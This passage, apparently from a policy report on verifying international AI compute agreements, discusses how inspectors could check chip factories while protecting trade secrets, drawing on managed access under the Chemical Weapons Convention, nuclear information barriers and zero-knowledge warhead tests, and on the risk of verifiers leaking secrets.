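Joint computation and zero-knowledge proofs, like signed logs, cannot show whether an entry was true, so inspectors would still have to enter the factory and check wafers at random.

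### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses a similar problem. It lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member country, and chemical companies feared that inspectors would see their processes. The treaty therefore allows "managed access", under which the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists. The host may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

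Random selection would work well in a chip factory, where inspectors could choose scanners or lots instead of buildings. Limited analysis would also work well. Chemical inspectors can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode that shows only matches with an agreed list, and a microscope could similarly show only whether a die matched its registered pattern. The duty to offer other evidence may be the most useful of these measures. A chipmaker that refused to show a recipe could instead let the verifier take apart a finished chip.

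Covering equipment would help much less in a chip factory than in a chemical plant, where a visitor can learn a lot from the pipes and vessels. Most of a chip factory's secrets are in its databases, which are what the verifier has come to check. The treaty's inspectors have also made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years, so the most demanding form of managed access has been tried only in exercises.

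### Shielded inspections of nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control offers stricter methods for protecting secrets, because the design of a warhead is more sensitive than almost anything in a chip factory. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on missiles while covers hid their exact shape. An inspector could similarly count wafers by looking at their edges through the side of a carrier, without seeing any circuits.

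The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a hidden object but shows inspectors only a green or red light, for example to indicate whether the object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The chip equivalent would be a sealed computer that reads a design file and shows a green light if the die is below a certain size and has no HBM interface. No arms treaty has yet used such a device on warheads, partly because the host fears it will leak secrets and the inspector fears the host has rigged it.

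Another method compares an object with a trusted example. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a physical zero-knowledge test for warheads. The host secretly loads a detector with the inverse of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. If the warhead is genuine, its image and the inverse add up to a blank picture, and the inspector learns only that the warhead matches. The inspector decides at random which detector to use on which warhead, so the host can't pair a fake warhead with a detector prepared to match it. Researchers later tested the idea on arrangements of small metal cubes.

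This kind of comparison carries over better to masks than to product types. Mask inspection tools already compare a plate with its pattern file, so a modified tool could show only the differences, and there should be almost none. A mask register provides the trusted example that warhead inspectors often lack. But no single example could represent every AI accelerator, so the comparison can confirm that D-4471 is the registered design but not what it is for.

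### Leaks from the verifier

Even if chipmakers accepted all of these methods, they could still object that the inspectors or their computers might leak secrets. In 1999, for example, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An EUV verifier would have access to TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron at once, which would make it a better target for spies than any one of them.

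Baker and colleagues warn that verifying AI agreements without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralise power. They recommend narrow limits on what verifiers examine and thorough vetting of any monitoring device. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the openness that proves compliance may also make a country less secure. For AI computing, they propose running privacy-preserving computations on secret data in a data centre that both sides have checked. An exposure log is so small that one jointly inspected computer in a locked room at the factory could process it in the same way.

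The verifier can best address the fear of hacking by holding very little data worth stealing. If its central database contained only hashes, proofs and quarterly totals, an intruder would learn less than many customers and equipment suppliers already know. However, the verifier could not then search old logs for a pattern it had only just learned to recognise. It would have to go back to each factory and ask the chipmaker to open the records again, so chipmakers would need to be legally required to preserve them.

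Preventing inspectors from leaking secrets is harder than securing a database. A chipmaker could have the right to reject individual inspectors, as countries do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with a limit on rejections so that it couldn't keep everyone out. TSMC would almost certainly refuse a Chinese engineer, and China might distrust an American one, which leaves few specialists who understand a modern chip layout. Many of them will have worked for a chipmaker or hope to do so later. The verifier could bar them from such jobs for several years after their last inspection, by which time the process they saw would no longer be the newest, but it would have to pay them enough to accept this.
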